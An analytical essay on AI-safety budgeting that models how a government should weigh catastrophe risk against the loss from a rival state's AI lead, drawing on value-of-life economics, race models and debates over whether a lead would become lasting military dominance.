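# Counting a rival state's lead in AI as a loss when governments decide what to spend on AI safety

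## What a government would pay to protect its own citizens from an AI catastrophe

A national cost-benefit calculation counts only a policy's effects on the country's own people. A government that applies this calculation to artificial intelligence (AI) has two large losses to fear. One is an AI catastrophe, an event in which AI kills or permanently disempowers most people, whichever country's system causes it. The other is a rival state reaching advanced AI first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but if it slows the country's own developers, it can also make a rival's lead more likely. The United States and China are the main case, though the reasoning applies to any state with a serious AI industry.

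Much of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Misuse could also cause a catastrophe, for example if a group used AI to design a virus worse than smallpox. Both dangers grow as AI systems become more capable. Developers are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Both efforts use large amounts of compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI systems.

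The catastrophe is easier to price if the rival stays out of the picture at first.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in the United States. It is not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

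Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to find out what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Researchers can ask them, or can look at what they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they get for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence. The Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million in 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

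If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) compares this with US GDP per head, around $85,000. Removing a 1% risk for all 330 million people in the US would therefore be worth $33 trillion, more than the country's annual output.

That is less strange than it sounds. GDP per head is one year's income, while the $100,000 protects all the years a person has left, perhaps forty of them. If the danger lies ten or twenty years off, the same sum works out at 5–10% of income a year. Jones also compares it with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. (Jones grants that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount.)

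This estimate extrapolates from wage and product studies of risks around 1 in 10,000 to a risk of 1%, which is a hundred times larger. People who would pay $1,000 to remove the small risk may not have $100,000 to remove the large one. Shulman and Thornley see a reason to adjust the estimate upward. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has recommended a higher value for cancer deaths than for accidental deaths because dying of cancer is more unpleasant, and the same could hold for death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

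### Whose lives enter the sum

US agencies weigh regulations using Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Under the version in force, which dates from 2003, analysts focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023 with a version that gave analysts more scope to include effects abroad. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the 2003 version reinstated in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB reinstated it that February.

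The case for a domestic focus is partly practical. Supporters of counting effects worldwide hope that doing so will encourage other countries to sign agreements and do their share. *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the 2023 draft, replies that negotiation and compliance are uncertain, so the main analysis should focus on people inside the country's borders.

Circular A-4 governs regulation, but an AI safety research budget is a spending programme, which falls under OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023). The 2023 revision of A-94 resembled the discarded version of A-4, but OMB had not withdrawn it when *Guidance Is Not Enough* went to press in 2025. Agencies also do not always put a money value on lives. In January 2026 the EPA moved to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, as Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary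 benefits of reducing air pollution*. The analysis below therefore applies the standard method, which the US government does not always use.

### How much spending the price supports

Knowing what a 1% risk is worth does not tell a government how much to spend, because the money may not remove the risk. Jones's model deals with this. One representative person splits income between consumption and safety spending. The spending lowers a one-time risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period of some years, and anyone who survives it enjoys the rest of a normal life. At the best split, the last dollar of safety spending does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Writing s for the share of income that goes to safety, Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three things:

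s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, that is about 180 years of consumption. Jones picks deliberately low numbers for the other two terms, an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. So it could be optimal to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

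In the fuller version of the model, the baseline assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that unlimited spending could remove half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% or if a life is valued at $5 million, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Jones also ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2%, and found that optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP.

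In 33.1% of those runs, the optimum was zero. Jones's rule of thumb is that this happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. This falls to 0.6 if the spending is a fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Optimal spending drops steeply to zero. It is still 5.9% of GDP when a fifth of the risk is removable, but nothing when only a tenth is.

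The annual percentages may be unreliable, because the equation appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls but only one year of lost consumption. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life ten years from now, after discounting, at roughly 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of GDP. This is only a quarter of what it costs, so spending 15.8% cannot be optimal.

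Charging for all ten years lowers the baseline optimum to zero, since the first dollar of safety spending brings only about 40 cents of benefit. The 1.8% becomes 1.8% of a single year's GDP, spread over the whole period. The result is very sensitive to the size of the risk. With Jones's other baseline numbers, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%, and at 5% the corrected optimum is around 8% of GDP a year. A 5% risk is not outlandish, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The model can still support very large sums, but only if the risk is higher than Jones's 1% or the spending is more effective than Jones assumes.

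### What the first few billion dollars buy

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular list of measures is worth its price. They count the risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, using the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if it is spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so each person's chance of dying in one during the decade is at least five ninths of 1.85%. After a small allowance for people who will die of something else first, US citizens face about a 1% risk over the decade, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

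AI accounts for a bit more than half of this, about 0.6%. The weak point is the assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time. Ord's 10% assumes a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, which now looks very late, and if AGI comes sooner, more of the risk falls in this decade.

Shulman and Thornley's list includes vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate that these measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For a population of 330 million Americans, that would avoid 181,500 expected deaths. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs fall at the start of the decade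 and all the benefit arrives at the end, and discount at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still more than the cost. On what they regard as more reasonable assumptions (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The figure of 0.1 points is a judgement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours, differing only in the things we are unsure about, and to accept that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This estimate is far more optimistic than Jones's. At his baseline effectiveness, spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of one year's US GDP, would reduce the risk by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much.

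The gap matters less for AI alone, because AI is a small part of the list. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for it, out of about $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest goes on pandemics. They do not say how much of the 0.1 points comes from AI work. But on their most cautious assumptions, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000, and it is hard to believe that a competent research programme would do less. To justify spending several percent of GDP, however, a government would need actual evidence that the money lowers the risk.

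The case for this spending does not depend on the welfare of people not yet born. Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on that premise because many voters reject it and because, taken seriously, it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, which no democracy would keep up for long. In their own calculation, about 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people alive in 2025, so the benefit to those people alone is around $517 billion, still above the cost. Jones's baseline puts zero value on future generations.

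Shulman and Thornley's calculation also works without counting foreign lives, though leaving them out rules out some measures. For example, on their cautious figures, the United States should not pay $1 trillion alone for a measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but a group of countries should if they share the cost.

### One buyer and no competitor

In both works, a single decision-maker pays to reduce a risk. Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. The only cost of this spending is lower consumption. It does not delay the technology, and the model has no rival country that could gain from a delay. Shulman and Thornley note that companies and nations racing to build AGI may cut corners, but they mention this as a reason to think the danger is real and do not include it in their comparison of $400 billion with $646 billion.

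A rival gains nothing when the United States buys a vaccine stockpile, but it can gain from some American AI safety measures. Testing a system for longer before release, or moving compute from building stronger systems to studying existing ones, may delay the home state as well as cost it money, and a rival may use the delay to get ahead. A full calculation has to estimate the monetary value of that lead and include it in the cost of the safety measure. It also has to allow for catastrophes that begin in the rival's laboratories, which the home state's spending may do little to prevent.

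## Adding the loss from a rival's lead to the calculation

Suppose two states are racing to build advanced AI, and one of them, the home state, is deciding how much to spend on safety. The home state wins the race with probability q. A catastrophe follows with probability a if the home state wins and b if the rival wins. Home citizens lose D in a catastrophe and L if the rival wins without one. Both losses are measured against the best outcome, in which the home state wins and no catastrophe follows.

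| What happens | Chance | Loss to home citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Home state first, no catastrophe | q·(1 − a) | 0 |
| Home state first, catastrophe | q·a | D |
| Rival first, catastrophe | (1 − q)·b | D |
| Rival first, no catastrophe | (1 − q)·(1 − b) | L |

Multiplying each loss by its chance and adding them up gives

expected loss = q·a·D + (1 − q)·[b·D + (1 − b)·L]

D is the same in both catastrophe rows because the deaths are equally bad whichever state's system causes them. If there is no rival, q is 1 and the formula becomes a·D, which is the loss that Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, try to reduce.

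The same formula is already in the literature, written in gains instead of losses. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe gives both states −C. Each state also has a safety level s, the chance that its own win does not end in catastrophe, which is 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses. The home state's expected payoff is then

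q·[s(home) − (1 − s(home))·C] + (1 − q)·[s(rival)·(1 − W) − (1 − s(rival))·C]

Subtracting this from 1, the payoff of a safe win, gives the loss. The first bracket becomes (1 − s(home))·(1 + C), and the second becomes (1 − s(rival))·(1 + C) + s(rival)·W. With a = 1 − s(home), b = 1 − s(rival), L = W and D = 1 + C, this is the formula above. D is 1 + C because people in a catastrophe miss out on the prize, worth 1, and also suffer the harm C.

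The government's best choice depends more on the ratio L/D than on either loss alone. The ratio is the highest risk of catastrophe that a government would accept to avoid a safe rival lead. If L/D is 0.3, the government is indifferent between a certain, safe rival lead and a gamble with a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of a safe home lead. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, the ratio is W/(1 + C), which cannot exceed 1. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the ratio is 0.5 when C is 1 and 0.2 when C is 4.

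### When a measure that slows the leader still pays

Take a safety measure that lowers a by δ. It might be a longer period of testing before release. It also takes time, so it lowers q by ε, which is its speed cost. To keep the algebra short, write R for b·D + (1 − b)·L, the expected loss once the rival has won. The expected loss goes from

q·a·D + (1 − q)·R

to

(q − ε)·(a − δ)·D + (1 − q + ε)·R

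Subtracting the second line from the first gives the saving: (q − ε)·δ·D + ε·a·D − ε·R. Dividing by D and putting R back in full, the saving is positive, before counting what the measure costs in money, only if

(q − ε)·δ > ε·[(b − a) + (1 − b)·L/D]

The left side is the safety gain. It includes the factor q − ε because making home systems safer helps only if the home state still wins.

The right side is the harm from being slower. With probability ε, the measure turns a home win into a rival win, which changes the risk of catastrophe from a to b. The term b − a is the size of that change. It is negative if the rival is more careful than the home state, and losing the race then brings some benefit. The other term, (1 − b)·L/D, is the loss from living behind the rival. It is multiplied by 1 − b because citizens live behind the rival only if the rival's AI does not cause a catastrophe first.

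Roussel and colleagues' thresholds for when a state should pause are special cases of this condition, with a pause as the measure.

The condition takes b and L as fixed, so it assumes that the rival does not react. Chevalier (2025) doubts this in *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper. Chevalier warns that if the United States puts costly limits on AI development, other countries may respond in ways that add to the risk, especially poorer ones that have more to gain from quick growth. Such responses would raise b.

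Roussel and colleagues end their game when someone wins, but they note that the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. The formula can account for this if *a* includes catastrophes that a defeated rival causes later. Home safety work may do little about those, so a measure's δ may be smaller than its effect on home systems suggests.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The home state has an 80% chance of being first (q = 0.8), and the risk of catastrophe is 10% whichever state is first (a = b = 0.10). A safety measure cuts the home state's risk by one percentage point (δ = 0.01) but lowers its chance of being first by two points (ε = 0.02).

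The left side of the condition is 0.78 × 0.01 = 0.0078. Since a and b are equal, the first term in the bracket is zero, and the right side is 0.02 × 0.9 × L/D = 0.018 × L/D. The measure is therefore worthwhile as long as L/D is below about 0.43.

At $10 million for each of 340 million Americans, D is $3.4 quadrillion. This counts every American as lost, though a catastrophe might not kill everyone, and leaves out whatever a safe US lead would have added to their lives. If the measure didn't slow the US, it would be worth 0.8 × 0.01 × D, or about $27 trillion. If slowing the US lowers its chance of leading by two percentage points and L/D is 0.3, the expected loss falls only from 15.4% to 15.16% of D, and the measure is worth about $8 trillion.

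Almost all of the $19 trillion difference comes from the extra chance that the home state ends up behind its rival. Less than $1 trillion comes from the measure being wasted when it loses the race.

| L/D | Value of the measure with its two-point speed cost | Largest speed cost at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $26.5 trillion | any |
| 0.1 | $20.4 trillion | 8.0 points |
| 0.3 | $8.2 trillion | 2.9 points |
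| 0.5 | −$4.1 trillion | 1.7 points |
| 0.8 | −$22.4 trillion | 1.1 points |
| 1 | −$34.7 trillion | 0.9 points |

A careless rival makes the measure harder to justify. If b is 0.20 instead of 0.10, the measure is worthwhile only while L/D is below about 0.36. If b is above 0.49, it is not worthwhile even when L is zero, because the danger of letting such a rival win the race outweighs the measure's benefit.

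With L/D at 0.3, each 0.1 percentage point drop in the home state's chance of being first costs it about $950 billion. The AI programmes on Shulman and Thornley's list cost up to $10 billion. On these numbers, a government considering a programme of that size should worry much more about whether it causes delay than about its price, and should pay a lot to get the same safety with less delay.

### Why these sums are ceilings

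These values are upper limits that assume a price of $10 million per life at any scale. There are good reasons to doubt that assumption, so a calculated value of $8 trillion is not a reason to spend that much on the measure.

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, call the value of a statistical life a "local measure", which holds only for small risks. They would expect someone to pay much more than this to avoid certain death, so the standard figure can understate how much people care about large risks. But they add that summing it across a population may not give a sensible total, and that for a whole country the total can easily exceed 40 years of projected GDP. The $3.4 quadrillion here is larger still, at nearly 120 years of US output at today's level of $85,000 per head. Even the $27 trillion comes to $80,000 for every American, almost a year's output per head.

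People may also not value avoiding extinction as much as the sum of the individual lives saved. Chevalier tests this with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By a rough estimate, about $3 billion of American spending cut the risk to the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, which implies about $0.75 million per life. At that price, the measure in the example would be worth about $2 trillion with no speed cost, and about $0.6 trillion with the speed cost and L/D still at 0.3. Chevalier does not conclude that the lower figure is right, since the public may be bad at judging very small probabilities. But the estimate suggests that governments in practice pay far less than the standard method implies.

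Finally, money has other uses, and they become more valuable as a government takes more of its citizens' income. In a simple linear version of Jones's baseline model, the best level of spending on safety is 40% of GDP a year. The full version gives 15.8%, because each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before and each extra dollar of lost consumption hurts more, which the linear version ignores. Both figures are too high because the model undercounts costs, but the gap between them gives an idea of how far a ceiling can exceed a sensible budget.

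The break-even condition avoids most of this because it contains no dollar amounts. If D and L are both too high by a factor of ten, their ratio is unchanged, and so is the conclusion about whether the delay is worth it. The ratio will be wrong, however, if the two losses are valued inconsistently. If a government values a catastrophe at $10 million a life but counts only lost exports and military spending for a rival's lead, L/D will be tiny and nearly every safety measure will pass. At $10 million a life, an L/D of 0.3 means that each American would lose the equivalent of $3 million from the rival's lead, or about 35 years of GDP per head.

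### Treating a rival's lead as no better than extinction

Some arguments about AI competition treat losing the race as the worst possible outcome. In the formula, that means setting L equal to or greater than D.

If L equals D, the expected loss simplifies to D × [1 − q·(1 − a)]. The government then cares only about q·(1 − a), the chance of a safe home win, and treats every other outcome as equally bad. The rival's risk b has dropped out, so the government would pay nothing to stop the rival's AI from killing its own citizens. It would still fund some safety at home, but only if doing so slowed development very little. In the worked example, the measure is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of being first by less than 0.9 points, so a reduction of two points is far too large.

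A government that thinks this way will also take large risks to win. Suppose it can raise its chance of being first from 50% to 80% by skipping safety work. If L equals D, it should do this even if its own risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to almost 44%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. Even if they think a rival's lead is less bad than extinction, with L/D at 0.3 and the rival's risk at 10%, the same improvement in the odds is worth letting the home risk rise to 20%.

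If L is infinite, no measure that slows the government at all can pass. The government would refuse to remove the entire 10% risk of catastrophe if doing so lowered its chance of being first by one in a million. A model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes close to this by assuming that states in a geopolitical contest put relative capability ahead of absolute safety, because strategic defeat is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a future one. Each side then cuts its work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) to the bare minimum, because doing more would slow it down. Since this result follows from the assumed priority, the model is not independent evidence that governments should behave this way.

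If L is greater than D, the expected loss falls as b rises, so the government would prefer the rival's AI to kill its citizens rather than leave them alive under the rival's dominance. That preference makes sense only if life under the rival is worse than death. An infinite L would also justify any sacrifice for even a tiny improvement in the odds of winning. Shulman and Thornley raise much the same objection to basing policy on longtermism.

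### Spending models and race models

Very little published work puts the two losses into one calculation. Growth models like Jones's usually have no competitor, while race models are used to study why competitors neglect safety and usually leave out the budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that growth models trade safety against consumption, whereas in its own model a single regulated lab divides its compute and a deadline represents the rival. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also treats the race models and the growth-and-risk models as separate literatures.

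*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that divides its compute between serving customers, improving AI and safety research while a foreign rival races at full speed. Without the rival, the best share of compute for improving AI is 0.06%, compared with 50% at full speed. With the rival, a leader using that 0.06% share loses its lead after about 14 months. It needs a share of at least 0.85% to stay ahead, and the best share that keeps the lead is 2.5%.

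So the rival makes a large difference in Gan's model, but the model treats the lead as a fixed requirement and doesn't assign it a value. In a separate part on agreements between the two countries, Gan does assign values, giving 1 to surviving and 4 to being in control. A safe rival lead then means losing 4 out of 5, so L/D is 0.8, well above the 0.43 at which the example measure stops being worthwhile. Gan says no evidence guides these values.

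*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a bachelor's thesis still in draft, is the only work that directly joins a spending model to a race model. It combines ideas from Jones with a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In its fuller version, two countries each divide their output between consumption, safety and the compute needed to build AGI. The leader moves first, and the loser gets 70% of the welfare that the winner enjoys after AGI arrives. AGI arrives sooner and at higher risk in the race than under a single planner. Safety spending can still be higher than the planner would choose, because the leader can keep the follower from racing by spending more on capabilities, which makes racing more expensive, or more on safety, which makes losing more acceptable.

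The 70% figure gives an L/D of 0.3. Currie bases it loosely on Japan, which lost the Second World War but had about 77% of US income per head by 1980. But that comparison measures income, and losing 30% of one's income is much less bad than losing 30% of the value of being alive. Currie's simpler model applies the cut to consumption and values a year of life at six years of consumption. At today's living standards, that makes L/D about 0.06.

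Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also weighs losing control of AI against losing the lead, but without a formula. Parrack assumes that going slower makes AI safer, and argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI compute. In the formula, this amounts to claiming that ε is small, perhaps even zero. If that is right, the measure is worthwhile at almost any finite L/D, and it matters much less whether the true ratio is closer to Currie's 0.06 or Gan's 0.8.

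## Whether a lead in AI would become lasting dominance

The formula treats the loss from a rival's lead, L, as a single number, but L is an average over very different futures. In some of them the rival is richer and better armed, and home citizens go on living much as they did before. In others the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder dominate the world. If p is the chance that a rival's lead ends in dominance, given that no catastrophe follows, then

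L = p × (loss under dominance) + (1 − p) × (loss from merely being behind)

The case for racing usually rests on a high p.

### The case that a lost lead stays lost

The best-known version of the argument is *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that once AI can do research, the leader can run billions of automated scientists and engineers and make decades of military progress in years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the US-led coalition in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could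 be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

A newer version appeared in the *Washington Post* in September 2026. The columnist Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence firm Anduril, who contrasts AI with Cold War missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more of them and closed the gap. A country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, Brose argues, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, and the country in front always has the better tool. (Anduril makes AI-driven weapons, so it would profit if governments accepted this.)

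The missile comparison leaves out that the weaker side could protect itself without catching up. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* points out that the Soviet Union could have fallen far behind and still had enough warheads to level every major American city. A permanent gap in AI is therefore a new kind of danger only if it also lets the leader neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons.

For a lead to become lasting dominance, five things have to be true:

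1. AI speeds up AI research enough to make the lead grow.
2. The lead survives copying, theft and sabotage.
3. Better AI turns into much greater military power.
4. Nuclear weapons no longer deter the leader.
5. The leader chooses to dominate.

### How fast AI improves AI

AI already helps to build better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from the main developers. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

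But a feedback loop does not by itself make a lead grow. Chip design has long had such a loop, because better chips help engineers design better ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the loop must be for progress to accelerate. Suppose a developer's algorithms become 1% more efficient. The AI becomes a better researcher, but the easiest discoveries have already been made. If the net effect is that new improvements arrive more than 1% faster, progress accelerates even with no extra people or chips. If they arrive exactly 1% faster, progress is steady, and if the effect is smaller, progress slows.

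This threshold also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose two countries have equal resources and one is seven months ahead. Above the threshold, the country with better algorithms grows faster, so the ratio between the two increases. At the threshold, the ratio stays the same. Below it, the leader slows down first and the ratio falls. In every case the follower reaches the leader's present level seven months later, but the size of the advantage those seven months give varies. Brose's claim that the follower can never catch up is right only above the threshold.

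Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has not yet reached the point where acceleration would sustain itself. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. To reach that point, a one-point gain on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after full automation. They cite estimates based on past progress in three areas of AI research. These estimates use a different measure, on which any value above 1 means acceleration, and their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. If nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months.

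The two results are compatible, since the 9% describes laboratories where people still do much of the work. But other constraints may well slow the loop down. Experiments use compute, and big training runs can take three months or more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that physical steps, such as manufacturing better chips, would also slow it. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that AI might become very good at optimising AI but not much better at anything else, which would make it of little use to an army.

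Heavy use of AI in the laboratories does not prove that progress has sped up. Chan and colleagues write that Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. But they warn that AI can do well on benchmarks without making real work more productive, and that developers' public reporting is patchy. Cunningham and colleagues list how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns, so their 9% figure is only a rough guide.

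Even a tenfold speed-up would not make every lead decisive. A seven-month lead would then equal about six years of progress at today's rate. Aschenbrenner imagines much the same pace for weapons, with a century of military progress in under a decade. At that pace, a country would need a lead of two or three years to match the 20-to-30-year gap of the Gulf War. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if progress sped up far more than tenfold, or if the first superintelligent systems were dangerous enough on their own, for instance at hacking.

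### Copying, theft and sabotage

Current estimates put China months behind the United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at several months or more. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute recalls that the usual figure used to be about seven months. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker from the US industry gives six to nine months and thinks the lead would be closer to 18 without distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. The 18-month figure is a guess from an industry that wants governments to act against distillation. The same speaker says that distillation keeps the copier behind, so copying seems to shorten a lead without ending it.

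Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. Developers use their most advanced systems internally first, and a country in the middle of an intelligence explosion might never release them. The gap between the countries' public models could then be smaller than the real gap, and the follower would have to steal the leader's best models to copy them.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think a rival state could probably steal a leading company's AI. On a common five-level scale of security, AI companies are at level two or three, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. The risk of theft is one of their reasons for thinking that winning the race may not bring domination. Another is that the winner may need a big lead. If AI capability were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at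 level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. A big lead is hard to get because following is easier than pushing the frontier forward, and because a state that fears being overtaken might sabotage its rival's data centres or even attack them.

They also consider the objection that an intelligence explosion could carry the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone reacts. They answer that such an explosion makes loss of control more likely, in which case no country dominates. That is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't lower p, because the formula already counts catastrophes caused by the rival losing control of its AI in b, the rival's chance of catastrophe. L covers only cases without a catastrophe, and in most of those the rival's government still controls a far more powerful AI than anyone else has.

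Their argument about theft and sabotage is stronger. Even Aschenbrenner concedes that China could easily steal American algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) unless security improves. This shows that an American lead is fragile, but L depends on how fragile a Chinese lead would be. American spies might find Chinese laboratories harder to penetrate. However, the United States has far more compute, which it would need to run and improve what it stole.

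The US monopoly on nuclear weapons is a limited precedent for a lead in AI. It lasted roughly four years, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, before the Soviet Union caught up, and it did not bring lasting dominance. But atomic bombs did not help to design better atomic bombs, whereas AI could help to design better AI. If that made progress ten times faster than it is today, a four-year lead would amount to forty years of progress at today's pace.

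### From better models to better weapons

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) replies in *The Race to What?* that someone would still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units, and that one country may have the best model while another has the best robots. McDonald and Burrows similarly argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that deploying AI at scale matters more than building the most powerful model.

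These objections count for more against an American lead than against a Chinese one. If factories matter as much as models, China is well placed to use whatever lead it gets. Aschenbrenner writes that it built about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States has. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers are aiming for wide use of AI across industry and services rather than AGI. That makes China less likely to reach AGI first, but better prepared to use it if it does. The objections are also weaker for software weapons, which need fewer factories. Chan and colleagues say that in cyberspace, an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

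*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how AI could produce hardware too. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI will be able to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold, because so much of that cost is office work. At two US rocket companies, research and development makes up 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

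However, the rocket companies' accounts support a smaller saving. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by 50–70%. To cut costs to a tenth of their current level, production would also have to become 70–80% cheaper, and a good part of production costs goes on welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale's argument also assumes that the lagging country's costs don't fall, but a country only months behind would soon have the same savings.

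### Nuclear weapons

A country that can still destroy its attacker after absorbing a first strike is very hard to dominate. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), therefore make the defeat of nuclear deterrence a condition for a decisive military advantage. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

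Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that they think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. An attacker could try to destroy all the weapons, cut the communications that control them, or shoot down whatever is launched in return. Destroying all the weapons would require finding every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at the same time, which no country can rehearse. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can also use decoys and jamming. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

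Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could overcome most of this. Radar satellites could spot submarines' wakes, lasers could detect the submarines themselves down to 200 metres, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender can always build more missiles than the attacker can stop. But if AI brings the cost of an interceptor down to $100,000, the attacker gains the advantage.

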